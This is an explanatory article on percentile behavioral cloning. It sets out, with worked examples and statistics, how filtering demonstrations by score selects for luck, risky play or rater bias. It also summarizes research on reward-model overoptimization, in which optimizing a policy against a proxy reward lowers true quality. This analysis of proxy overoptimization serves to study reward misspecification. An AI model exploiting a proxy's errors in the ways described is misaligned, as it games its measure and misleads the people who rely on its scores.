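# Luck and skill in top-percentile filtering of demonstrations: regressional Goodhart and the winner's curse

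## What is top-percentile filtering, and why can its winners be lucky?

Top-percentile filtering is a method of choosing training data for a machine-learning system. Developers rank recorded behavior by a score, keep only the top part, and train the system to imitate it. Suppose a laboratory has recordings of a thousand plays of one video game, by people of very different ability, each with a final point total. The laboratory keeps the hundred recordings with the highest totals and trains a program to imitate them.

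Each recording is a *demonstration*, as is a robot arm's path under human control or a written answer to a question. The program learns a *policy* from demonstrations, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The point total is the *return*, the sum of the rewards collected in one episode. It is the usual score in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works with rewards. The laboratory keeps one tenth of the data here, and this share is called the retained fraction *p*. A stricter filter has a smaller *p*.

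The simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations is *behavioral cloning*. The trainer splits every recording into pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took there, then makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy π by minimizing the average of −log π(*a* | *s*) over all the pairs. This formula doesn't include the return, so moves from bad games count as much as moves from good ones, and a policy trained on both tends to perform unevenly. For example, if 300 of the thousand players cross a river by the bridge, which is the better route, and 700 wade, a well-trained clone will use the bridge about 30 percent of the time.

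Filtering is a crude but easy remedy for this. The laboratory keeps the same training method but uses only the data from the best-scoring players. Researchers call this percentile behavioral cloning, or %BC. If 60 of the hundred best-scoring players used the bridge, the clone of those hundred will use it about 60 percent of the time.

### Score, skill and luck

The hundred games with the highest totals are not the hundred best-played games. Write *U* for the score of a demonstration and *V* for its skill, meaning the score that the same way of playing would earn on average over many repetitions with fresh chance events. Whatever is left over is noise, *X*:

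*U* = *V* + *X*

In a game, *X* comes from chance in the task, such as the cards a player draws, an opponent's blunder, or where an enemy happens to appear. For a robot, it may come from the object's starting position. When people supply the scores, *X* is mostly measurement error, since a rater can misread an answer, get tired, or be more generous than other raters. With upvotes, *X* also includes the size of the audience. If two equally good answers each please one reader in fifty, the one with ten thousand readers gets about 200 votes and the one with five hundred readers gets about 10.

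Real collections of recordings lie between two extremes. If the game involves no chance, *X* is always zero and the filter selects the most skilled play, as its users hope. If all thousand recordings come from one player who plays the same way every time, *V* is constant and the ranking reflects only luck, so a clone trained on the top hundred learns about as much as it would from any other hundred.

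Demonstrations that pass the filter have, on average, positive luck. Among all demonstrations of a given skill *v*, the noise *X* averages zero by definition. A demonstration passes a threshold *c* only if *X* ≥ *c* − *v*, so the threshold removes the lowest values of *X* and raises the average of those that remain. This happens at every level of skill at which some demonstrations fail, whether or not the noise follows a bell curve. As long as the noise is independent of skill, a more skilled demonstration still has a better chance of passing, so the selected group is more skilled than the collection it came from, though less skilled than its scores suggest.

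### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

Statisticians have known a version of this since the nineteenth century. Francis Galton first noticed it in seeds, where large parents produced offspring smaller than themselves and very small parents produced larger ones. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he studied the heights of 930 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. The children deviated from the population's middle height, 68¼ inches, by only two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did. Galton attributed this to ancestry, arguing that a child inherits partly from a long line of forebears whose average height is ordinary, which dilutes the parents' influence. But his table also showed the effect in the other direction.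 The mid-parents of exceptional children deviated only one-third as much as the children did, and children do not pass height on to their parents. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, therefore treats the effect as statistical rather than genetic, and as one that can arise wherever people take repeated measurements.

Senn's main illustration is a threshold filter. He simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions with no treatment in between. The population mean was close to 90 mmHg both times, and the two readings had a correlation of just under 0.8. On the first occasion, 285 people had readings above 95 mmHg, the limit for high blood pressure. A clinic that calls back only those 285 will find that their average has dropped by more than 2 mmHg without any treatment. People whose readings were normal the first time and high the second would offset this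 drop, but the clinic does not call them back. In the same way, if the laboratory's hundred top scorers played again exactly as before, their average would most likely fall.

The idea of the winner's curse comes from the oil business. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits it to three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who published it in 1971. Several companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each company's experts estimate that worth. The estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and some far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, so the winner has usually overestimated. The overestimation tends to be worse when there are more rivals. A bidder may be pleased to beat two or three others, the engineers wrote, but "how should he feel if he won against 50 others?"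 Their answer was "Ill." A later mathematical paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, supported their hypothesis and found that it held much more generally.

Whether oil companies lost money this way is less certain. Thaler reports one analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969, that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease at a 12.5 percent discount rate, with 62 percent of the leases dry. A second analysis of the same sales, using different assumptions about prices and discounting, found that the firms would have made profits, although 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have done better by bidding less. Classroom experiments give cleaner evidence. Bazerman and Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars worth $8 each. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Thaler distinguishes between a prize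 worth less than the winner paid and one worth merely less than the winner estimated. Only the second kind of disappointment applies to filtering demonstrations, where nobody pays a price.

The winner's curse can also occur without an auction. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a single decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty such options, it would average about 2.04.

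A percentile filter accepts everything above a line rather than picking a single winner. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) gave that name to this case, in which people systematically overvalue any uncertain prospect they choose because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks described it as the most general of the three curses.

Regression to the mean and the winner's curse share their arithmetic, and writers often use the names interchangeably, but they describe different events. Regression to the mean appears on repeated measurement, when the top hundred play again and score less, and the bottom hundred score more. The winner's curse concerns the estimate attached to a selected winner. It occurs as soon as someone takes the average total of the top hundred games as the quality of the training set, even if nobody plays again.

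*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) discusses the curse in systems that learn which treatment to give to whom. A system that optimizes against a predictive model can exploit the model's errors, so the resulting policy performs worse than predicted. The usual protection is to evaluate the policy on data held out from the optimization. According to the paper, this corrects the estimate but does nothing to produce a better policy if the current one is ineffective. The difference between correcting the estimate and improving the policy is even clearer in behavioral cloning, because the scores of the hundred games aren't used in training. An inflated average score can mislead people who expect the clone to match it, but what the clone learns depends on which games were selected.

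### Four ways for a score to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort these breakdowns into four kinds that Garrabrant had proposed in December 2017. In their formal setting, a "regulator" cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*. It chooses a threshold *c* and admits only states whose metric is at least *c*. If *c* is the hundredth-highest point total, this is exactly the laboratory's filter, with *M* as *U* and *G* as *V*.

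The effect described so far is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. Some of the hundred games were selected because of lucky cards. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four types of Goodhart effect because it affects every inexact metric.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relation between metric and goal fails at extreme values of the metric. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. In the video game, points may track good play closely up to some level, while the highest totals all come from a bug that awards the same bonus repeatedly. Games that exploit the bug would make up little of the data kept by a top-half filter, but might make up all of the data kept by a top-one-percent filter.

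In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a company might notice that its top-rated answers usually contain references, and have its staff paste references into weaker answers so that more of them pass the filter. This raises the ratings without improving the answers. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims, such as contributors who learn that the company pays for demonstrations above a certain number of upvotes and get their friends to vote.

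Selection alone is enough to cause the regressional and extremal effects, while the causal effect requires an intervention and the adversarial effect requires a second agent. When a laboratory filters a fixed set of recordings by rank, the filter itself can therefore select lucky games and strange behavior at the top of the scale. Padding and vote-buying cause harm earlier, while recordings are still being added.

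### Three sources of noise

When a learner copies behavior, the damage from the noise *X* depends on whether *X* affects the behavior it copies. Treating *X* as formless is therefore not good enough for such a learner, though it often is for estimating *V*.

The noise may be unrelated to anything the demonstrator did. If a lucky deal of the cards lifts a mediocre player into the top hundred, the player's decisions are still mediocre, and the clone learns them. This kind of luck dilutes the benefit of filtering, but the clone doesn't learn any particular bad habit from it.

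The noise may instead come from risky behavior, which exposes only some players to chance. Suppose half of the thousand players take a safe route that always scores 10 points, and the other half take a gamble that scores 30 points one time in five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6. About a hundred gamblers will win, and their games will make up the top tenth, so the filter for high scores will select for gambling. Because the player gambles in every demonstration that remains, the clone will always gamble and average 6 points. A clone trained on all thousand games would split its choices evenly and average 8.

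The noise may instead be correlated with a recurring feature of the demonstrations. If raters tend to give longer answers higher marks than the content deserves, the top tenth will contain too many long answers, and a clone will learn to write long answers. This error is harder to catch than the other two. Replaying the lucky card games or the winning gambles would lower the scores and reveal the luck, but a second set of raters with the same preference for length would give the same answers high marks again.

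## How much of an extreme score is noise?

How a high-scoring game's lead over the average divides between skill and luck depends on how much each of the two varies across the collection. The division has an exact formula when skill *V* and noise *X* are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, although noise with heavier tails can behave very differently. The formula depends on the *reliability* of the score, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in skill:

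*h*² = Var(*V*) / Var(*U*) = Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

Reliability is 0 when the scores are pure noise and 1 when they contain no noise. Its square root, *h*, is the correlation between score and skill.

### The skill behind a single score

Let *μ* be the average score, which is also the average skill because the noise averages zero. Now consider the quantity

*W* = (*V* − *μ*) − *h*²(*U* − *μ*)

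The covariance of *V* with *U* is just Var(*V*), since the noise is independent of skill. The covariance of *W* with *U* is therefore Var(*V*) − *h*²Var(*U*), which is zero by the definition of *h*². Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so *W* averages zero at every score *u*. Rearranging gives

*E*[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *μ* + *h*²(*u* − *μ*)

Demonstrations that scored exactly *u* have an average skill of *μ* + *h*²(*u* − *μ*), where *μ* is the average score. The rest of their lead over the average, (1 − *h*²)(*u* − *μ*), is noise. The expected share of noise in the lead is therefore 1 − *h*² at every percentile, but the expected amount of noise grows with the score. If *h*² is 0.5, luck accounts for an average of 1 point in games that score 2 points above the average, and 3 points in games that score 6 above.

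Noise averages zero among games of equal skill, but not necessarily among games selected for high scores. Brennan (2012) explains the difference in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*. In classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in educational testing, people with a true score of *v* score *v* on average, but people who all scored *u* do not necessarily have an average true score of *u*. A very high total can come from exceptional skill with ordinary luck, or from good skill with good luck, and the second combination is more common because exceptional skill is rare. According to Brennan, errors average zero in a group of examinees as long as nobody selected the group by its scores, but a percentile filter selects games by their scores.

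Kelley (1927) applied the formula to school tests in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*. He defined a pupil's true score as the average over an infinite number of similar forms of the same test, much as *V* is an average over many repetitions of the same play. In his example, Mary Doe scores 90 on a reading test with a reliability of 0.75, and the average for her grade is 66. The estimate of her true score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 66 = 84, so 6 of the 24 points by which she exceeded the average are probably luck.

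The estimate can still be too high or too low. Among demonstrations with the same score, skill has a standard deviation of √(*h*²(1 − *h*²)) times the standard deviation of the scores. For Mary, Kelley calculated a probable error of 4.6 points, meaning that half of such estimates would be off by more than that. If her score of 90 were used as the estimate instead, the probable error would be 5.4. Kelley also warned that the usual standard error is too small for a difference chosen because it is the largest of several.

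*Kelley's Paradox* (Wainer, 2000) describes the calculation as moving an observed score toward the mean of the examinee's group. As Brennan points out, an examinee therefore has as many different estimates as groups they belong to. If Mary belonged to a reading club with an average of 80, and the reliability were the same there, her estimate would be 87.5 instead of 84.

If Kelley's formula uses the same mean and reliability for every demonstration, its estimates keep the order of the raw scores. The laboratory could apply the formula to all thousand of its games and estimate more accurately how good the top hundred are, but the same hundred would pass the filter. The order can change only if the formula uses different means or reliabilities for different groups.

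The same equation appears in work on reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for a predicted reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise. They interpret this to mean that the effort spent raising the predicted reward goes to true reward and noise in proportion to their variances.

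### From one score to a filtered group

Because the formula is a straight line, it also works for averages. The average skill of the hundred selected games exceeds the collection's average by *h*² times the lead in their average score. Plant and animal breeders know this relation as the *breeder's equation*:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The breeder's equation is *R* = *h*²*S*. The selection differential, *S*, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average on some trait. The response, *R*, is how far their offspring exceed it, and *h*² is the heritability of the trait. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selection, traces elements of the equation to Karl Pearson in 1903 and credits Jay Lush with popularizing it in 1937. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested the equation on language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions.

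For a percentile filter, *S* is how far the average score of the selected demonstrations exceeds the average of all demonstrations, and *R* is the same difference in skill. *R* describes the training data, not the trained policy, which may perform better or worse than that data.

*Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example in which five selected parents average 37 in a population that averages 30. With a heritability of 0.3, the expected gain in the next generation is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. But the parents with the highest values had the fewest offspring. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring lowers the parents' average advantage from 7 to 4.7 and the expected gain to 1.41. A similar weighting occurs in behavioral cloning, because longer demonstrations supply more pairs of situation and action. If the best games are also the shortest, the average quality of the training pairs will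 be lower than the average quality of the games.

The equation also requires expected skill to be a linear function of score. If the relation were curved, two selected groups with the same average score could differ in average skill, so *S* alone would not determine *R*.

The size of *S* depends on how strict the filter is and on how widely the scores spread. Dividing *S* by the standard deviation of the scores removes the second influence and leaves the *selection intensity*, *i*. For normally distributed scores, *i* depends only on the retained fraction *p*. Let *z* be the threshold that a fraction *p* of scores exceed, in standard deviations above the mean, and let φ(*z*) = e^(−*z*²/2)/√(2π) be the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The average of all values above *z* is the integral of *t*φ(*t*) from *z* upward, divided by *p*. Since *t*φ(*t*) is the derivative of −φ(*t*),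 the integral equals φ(*z*), and so

*i*(*p*) = φ(*z*) / *p*

For the top 10 percent, *z* is 1.282 and φ(*z*) is 0.1755, which gives an intensity of 1.755.

Selection intensity rises slowly as the filter tightens. Walsh (2020), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, lists 0.798 for the top 50 percent, 1.755 for the top 10 percent and 2.665 for the top 1 percent. Groen Kennisnet's table *From selected proportion to selection intensity* gives 3.960 for the top 0.01 percent. Tightening the filter from the top 1 percent to the top 0.01 percent therefore leaves a hundredth as many demonstrations but raises the intensity by just under half.

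These figures are for large collections, and Walsh (2013) notes that they are slightly too high for small ones. The best of ten scores, for example, averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean rather than 1.755. When the filter keeps a hundred games out of a thousand, the difference is negligible.

To express the gain in units of skill, substitute *S* = *i* × SD(*U*) into the breeder's equation. Since SD(*V*) is *h* × SD(*U*), the result is

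*R* = *h*² × *i*(*p*) × SD(*U*) = *h* × *i*(*p*) × SD(*V*)

The true gain is therefore *h* · *i*(*p*) standard deviations of skill, compared with *i*(*p*) for a perfect measure. At a reliability (*h*²) of 0.2, for instance, keeping the top 10 percent gains 0.78 standard deviations, slightly less than a perfect measure would gain by keeping the top half.

### A worked example

Suppose skill and noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and their reliability, *h*², is 0.5. Kelley considered a reliability of this size "very poor" for placing individual pupils, even after the correction toward the mean, though he thought it about as good as a careful teacher's judgment.

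| Retained fraction | Selection intensity | Average lead in score | Average lead in skill | Average luck | Fraction that a perfect measure would keep for the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 65% |
| 25% | 1.271 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 44% |
| 10% | 1.755 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 26% |
| 1% | 2.665 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 8% |

The top 10 percent average 2.48 above the mean in score but only 1.24 above it in skill. A laboratory with a perfect measure of skill could reach the same average skill by keeping the top 26 percent, which would give it more than two and a half times as much training data. In a collection of a thousand games, the hundred with the highest scores would include, on average, only about 47 of the hundred most skillful games. About five would be below the collection's average in skill.

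Tightening the filter from the top 10 percent to the top 1 percent discards nine tenths of the remaining games. The average score rises by another 1.29, half from skill and half from luck. In this model a stricter filter always raises the average skill of the selected games, but it also raises their average luck, so someone who judges the games by their scores will overestimate their skill by more.

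### Averaging several scores

Several raters can score the same answer, or a robot can repeat the same motion several times. If the noise in the *k* scores is independent, averaging them leaves the skill component unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by *k*. The reliability of the average is then

Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)/*k*) = *kh*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*h*²)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. In the worked example, two scores raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.67, four to 0.8 and nine to 0.9, so each additional score adds less than the one before.

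If each game were scored four times and the scores averaged, the top 10 percent would be 1.57 above average in skill instead of 1.24, and luck would still add about 0.39 to their average scores. With one score per game, a laboratory would have to keep only the top 3.4 percent to get equally skillful games.

Repeated scoring lowers the selection intensity, though, when it takes the place of scoring more candidates. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* considers a breeder who can make 500 measurements and must keep 50 animals. Measuring 500 animals once lets the breeder keep the top 10 percent, with an intensity of 1.75. Measuring 100 animals five times each means keeping half of them, with an intensity of only 0.79. If the reliability of one measurement is 0.5, the five measurements make the ranking about 1.29 times as accurate, which is far too little to make up for the lost intensity. Even with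 a reliability near zero, repeated measurement would only match the other plan. Repeated scores are therefore most useful when the collection is already fixed, or when a new demonstration costs much more than another score.

A demonstrator's average score over many demonstrations is more reliable than the score of one demonstration because good and bad luck partly cancel. If a player plays 25 games in exactly the same way, each score reflects the same skill but independent luck. If a single game's score has a reliability of 0.5, the average of the 25 scores has a reliability of 0.96. The laboratory could rank players by their averages and keep all the games of the best players, including those in which they had bad luck.

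Real players don't play equally well every time, which limits this method. Suppose the skill variance of 1 consists of 0.6 from differences between players and 0.4 from differences between one player's games. A single total then measures a player's usual skill with a reliability of only 0.6/2 = 0.3, while the average of 25 totals has a reliability of 0.91. But the average is the same for all of a player's games, so we can't use it to tell which of them the player played best. It accounts for about 58 percent of the variance in the skill of individual games, compared with 50 percent for each game's own total. Averaging more games could not raise the 58 percent above 60.

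### Estimating reliability

Nobody observes skill directly, so a single set of scores isn't enough to work out how much of its variance is noise. Two sets are enough if their errors are independent. Let *U*₁ = *V* + *X*₁ and *U*₂ = *V* + *X*₂ be two scores for the same demonstration, with noise that is independent of skill and equally large in both. Then

Cov(*U*₁, *U*₂) = Var(*V*) + Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂)

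When the two errors are independent, the last term is zero. Dividing by the variance of the scores then gives *h*², so the correlation between the two sets of scores is an estimate of reliability. Brennan lists four equivalent expressions for reliability: this correlation, the squared correlation between observed and true scores, the share of variance due to true scores, and one minus the share due to error. Only the first can be calculated from observed scores alone.

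Kelley demonstrated the method with 36 sixth-grade pupils who took two forms of a paragraph-meaning test. Their scores on the two forms had a correlation of 0.752. Because there were so few pupils, this estimate had a probable error of 0.048, meaning there was an even chance that it was off by at least that much.

Reliability depends on the collection as well as on the scoring method. Kelley considered a reliability figure of little use unless one also knew how widely ability varied in the group tested. In the worked example, the reliability *h*² is 0.5 for a mixed group of players. If a laboratory collected games only from experts, whose skill had a standard deviation of 0.5 rather than 1, then with the same amount of luck *h*² would fall to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A filter that works well on a mixed collection can therefore do much worse on one already limited to good players.

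The same problem arises when a laboratory rescores only its top hundred games. Because the filter has removed most of the variation in the first scores, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be only about 0.23, even though the reliability in the whole collection is 0.5. The drop in the average is a better guide to reliability. The hundred games' average lead was 2.48 the first time and would be about 1.24 the second time, and the ratio is 0.5, the correct reliability.

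Overall agreement between scores may also fail to predict how well selection will work. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models after randomly reversing different shares of the preferences in the training data. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and measured how often the others agreed with it about which of two answers was better. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the best of several answers and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar agreement sometimes led to quite different results. The order of the best answers seemed to matter more in reinforcement learning, where the optimization was stronger.

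Correlated errors make a score look more reliable than it is, because Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) adds to the apparent variance of skill. In an extreme case, a laboratory replays a computer game with the same random seed, the number that determines the chance events. The same cards come up every time, so playing the same way earns the same total, and the estimated reliability is 1 even if luck decided the result.

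Breeders face this problem when they measure an animal repeatedly. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* distinguishes heritability from *repeatability*, which also counts environmental effects that persist across all of an animal's measurements. Repeatability can therefore be higher than heritability, and averaging more measurements doesn't remove these effects.

Raters who all favor long answers cause the same kind of error. If half of the noise variance in the worked example comes from a preference that all the raters share, and the other half is independent, the true reliability of one rating is still 0.5, but two raters' scores will correlate at (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A laboratory that takes 0.75 as the reliability will calculate from the Spearman–Brown formula that four ratings raise it to 0.92. The actual figure is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5/4), or about 0.62, and even unlimited raters with this preference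 could not raise it above 0.67.

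## Can stricter filtering make the selected demonstrations worse?

Stricter filtering could lower the average skill of the selected games below what a looser filter would give, or even below the average of the whole unfiltered collection. Neither happens when skill and noise are independent and normally distributed, because expected skill then rises steadily with the score. Raising the threshold therefore always removes the games with the lowest expected skill among those still in the set.

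Gao and colleagues used this result to reason about a decline they had observed in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, as imperfect proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimization increased, the gold score first rose and then fell.

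One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. But single questions don't follow the average trend neatly, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

To describe the average trend, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy from its starting point. Their distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling, the average gold score followed

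*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

which rises at first, peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then falls. They chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to *n* = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, *βd* became *β* log *d*.

If the proxy's only error were independent normal noise, the gold score could only rise with the proxy score. Since it fell, Gao and colleagues inferred that either the noise wasn't normal or another kind of Goodhart effect was present. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to *d*, so they took the gap between its slope and *α* as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attributed most of the *β* term, which causes the decline, to extremal Goodhart. This reading is plausible, but the curve alone can't establish it, because some kinds of independent noise also produce a rise followed by a fall.

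### Scores with unequal reliability

The normal-noise result assumes that every score is equally noisy. Suppose 5 percent of the laboratory's games came from a version with a random jackpot, which gives their scores noise with a standard deviation of 5. The noise in the other 95 percent has a standard deviation of 0.5. Skill averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1 in both versions.

An ordinary game's score has a reliability of 1/1.25 = 0.8, so an ordinary game with score *u* has an expected skill of 0.8*u*. A jackpot game's score has a reliability of 1/26, so its expected skill is *u*/26. If the laboratory doesn't know which version a game came from, the game's expected skill is the average of these two figures, weighted by how common each version is among games with that score.

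At a score of 2, about 95 percent of the games are ordinary, and expected skill is about 1.5. A score of 4 is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean for an ordinary game, so very few ordinary games reach it. At that score, 84 percent of the games are jackpot games, and expected skill is only 0.65. At a score of 6, almost every game is a jackpot game, and expected skill is 0.23.

The effect on a percentile filter is large:

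| Retained fraction | Average score | Average skill | Share of jackpot games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.69 | 5% |
| 25% | 1.72 | 1.07 | 9% |
| 10% | 2.63 | 1.36 | 19% |
| 5% | 3.50 | 1.37 | 34% |
| 1% | 7.14 | 0.29 | 99% |

The best filter keeps about 7 percent of the games, with an average skill of 1.40. Tightening it to 1 percent more than doubles the average score, but average skill falls to less than half that of the top 50 percent, which can't be detected from the scores alone.

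*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) examines a similar problem in judging people by their success. In its model, as described in *A normative theory of luck*, early success leads to further success more strongly in some contexts than in others. Exceptional results tend to come from the contexts where this effect is strongest, and there early luck can overwhelm merit. The most successful people may therefore have less merit than those who did moderately well. In two older models by James March, from 1977 and 1991, expected merit levels off at high performance rather than falling. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) similarly shows that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a big hit, may be a poor forecaster.

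### Heavy-tailed noise

Reliability can also vary by degrees. A mixture of normal distributions with many different variances, such as Student's *t*-distribution, can have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as *x* grows.

In a 2023 forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explained why tails matter. Extreme values of a normal distribution become rare very quickly. Among values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least 5 above it. If skill and noise are both normal, a very large value of either is so improbable that a very high total usually combines a moderate amount of each. When both tails are heavy, a high total usually comes almost entirely from one of the two, and this is usually the noise if its tail is heavier. For tails that shrink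 like e^(−*x*^*c*), the pattern changes at *c* = 1.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, found an exact condition for a simple case. Half of the players have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0, and all draw their noise from the same distribution. Write *T*(*x*) for the probability that the noise exceeds *x*. A skilled player passes a threshold *c* with probability *T*(*c* − 1) and an unskilled player with probability *T*(*c*), so the ratio of skilled to unskilled players who pass is

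*T*(*c* − 1) / *T*(*c*)

This ratio can't be less than 1, so the filter never selects a group worse than the original. Whether a higher threshold improves the selected group depends on the hazard function λ(*x*), the density of the noise at *x* divided by *T*(*x*). An unskilled player right at the threshold has noise of *c*, and a skilled one has noise of *c* − 1, so λ(*c*) and λ(*c* − 1) are the rates at which the unskilled and skilled groups lose members as the threshold rises. The logarithm of the ratio changes at the rate λ(*c*) − λ(*c* − 1) as *c* rises, so a higher threshold improves the selected group if λ(*c*) is greater than λ(*c* − 1) and makes it worse if λ(*c*) is smaller.

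For normal noise the hazard always increases, and stricter filtering always helps. For exponential noise it is constant, so beyond a certain point a higher threshold makes no difference. For Cauchy noise, which is a *t*-distribution with one degree of freedom, the hazard increases and then decreases. With standard Cauchy noise, the best filter keeps 37.5 percent of the players, and 67 percent of those are skilled. Among the top 10 percent the figure is 57 percent, and among the top 1 percent it is 51 percent, hardly better than no filter. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the corresponding figures are 74, 87 and 95 percent. (Cauchy noise has no average, so skill in this example means a player's median result.)

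Denrell and colleagues proved that, as the threshold rises without limit, the skilled share returns to one half if and only if the noise is *long-tailed*. Noise is long-tailed if a value that exceeds a very high level will almost certainly also exceed that level plus any fixed amount. With such noise, a player with a skill of 1 is only slightly more likely to pass a very high threshold than a player with a skill of 0.

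Their paper simulates business firms, and its results depend heavily on whether luck persists. In each round, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10 percent of 50 firms. When each firm kept the luck it had drawn from a Cauchy distribution on entry, firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When firms drew new luck every round, the skilled share kept rising. Raising the threshold on one set of scores resembles the first simulation, while rescoring the surviving games before each new cut resembles the second.

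In a two-level model, skill has a maximum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, instead allowed skill to have an upper tail. They proved two theorems about the average skill of everything scoring above a threshold *t* as *t* grows without limit. Both require noise that is independent of skill.

- In the first theorem, average skill returns to the average of the whole collection. The noise must be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed: at very high levels, the sum of two draws is twice as likely as one draw to exceed the level. Skill must have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail, so that *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* > 1.
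- In the second, average skill grows without limit. The noise tail must shrink so fast that P(*X* > *t* + 1) / P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero, as it does for normal noise. Skill can have any distribution with a finite mean and no upper bound.

Some noise meets neither condition. If skill is normal and the noise is exponential, both with a standard deviation of 1, the average skill of the selected demonstrations levels off at 1 above the overall mean as the filter gets stricter.

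These theorems describe a limit that a real filter may never approach. The noise in the jackpot example meets the second theorem's condition because its far tail shrinks like that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, so average skill would eventually grow without limit as the filter gets stricter. But a jackpot game would need a score of about 48, more than nine standard deviations above the jackpot mean, to match the expected skill of a game with a score of 2.8. At any percentile a laboratory could use, light-tailed noise of this kind does as much harm as heavy-tailed noise.

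Kwa and colleagues call the outcome of the first theorem "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader of the original post objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The post's authors replied that they had wanted to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old ability when it learns a new one. They agreed that independent noise can't push the result below the starting point. A laboratory with a fixed collection would still be worse off, because it would have thrown away most of its data to get games of average quality.

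### Noise that depends on skill

When luck is not independent of skill, a filter can select demonstrations that are worse on average than the unfiltered collection. Suppose the jackpot version attracts weaker players, whose skill averages −1 instead of 0. Average skill is then −0.05 in the whole collection but about −0.45 in the top 1 percent. The same thing happened in the video game, where the gamblers who crowded out the safe players had more variable scores and were also worse players.

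Several readers criticized the independence assumption in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* One pointed out that people usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, but it may be uninformative elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people but would indicate very little in a world full of smiling dummies, so errors of this kind don't behave like independent noise.

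One of the post's authors expected similar results to hold under weaker assumptions, perhaps only that the noise averages zero and has a light tail at every level of skill. A counterexample, which Kwa and colleagues repeat in their paper, shows that these conditions are not enough. In it, skill is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and noise has a variance of 4 when skill lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, because reaching them by skill alone is far less likely.

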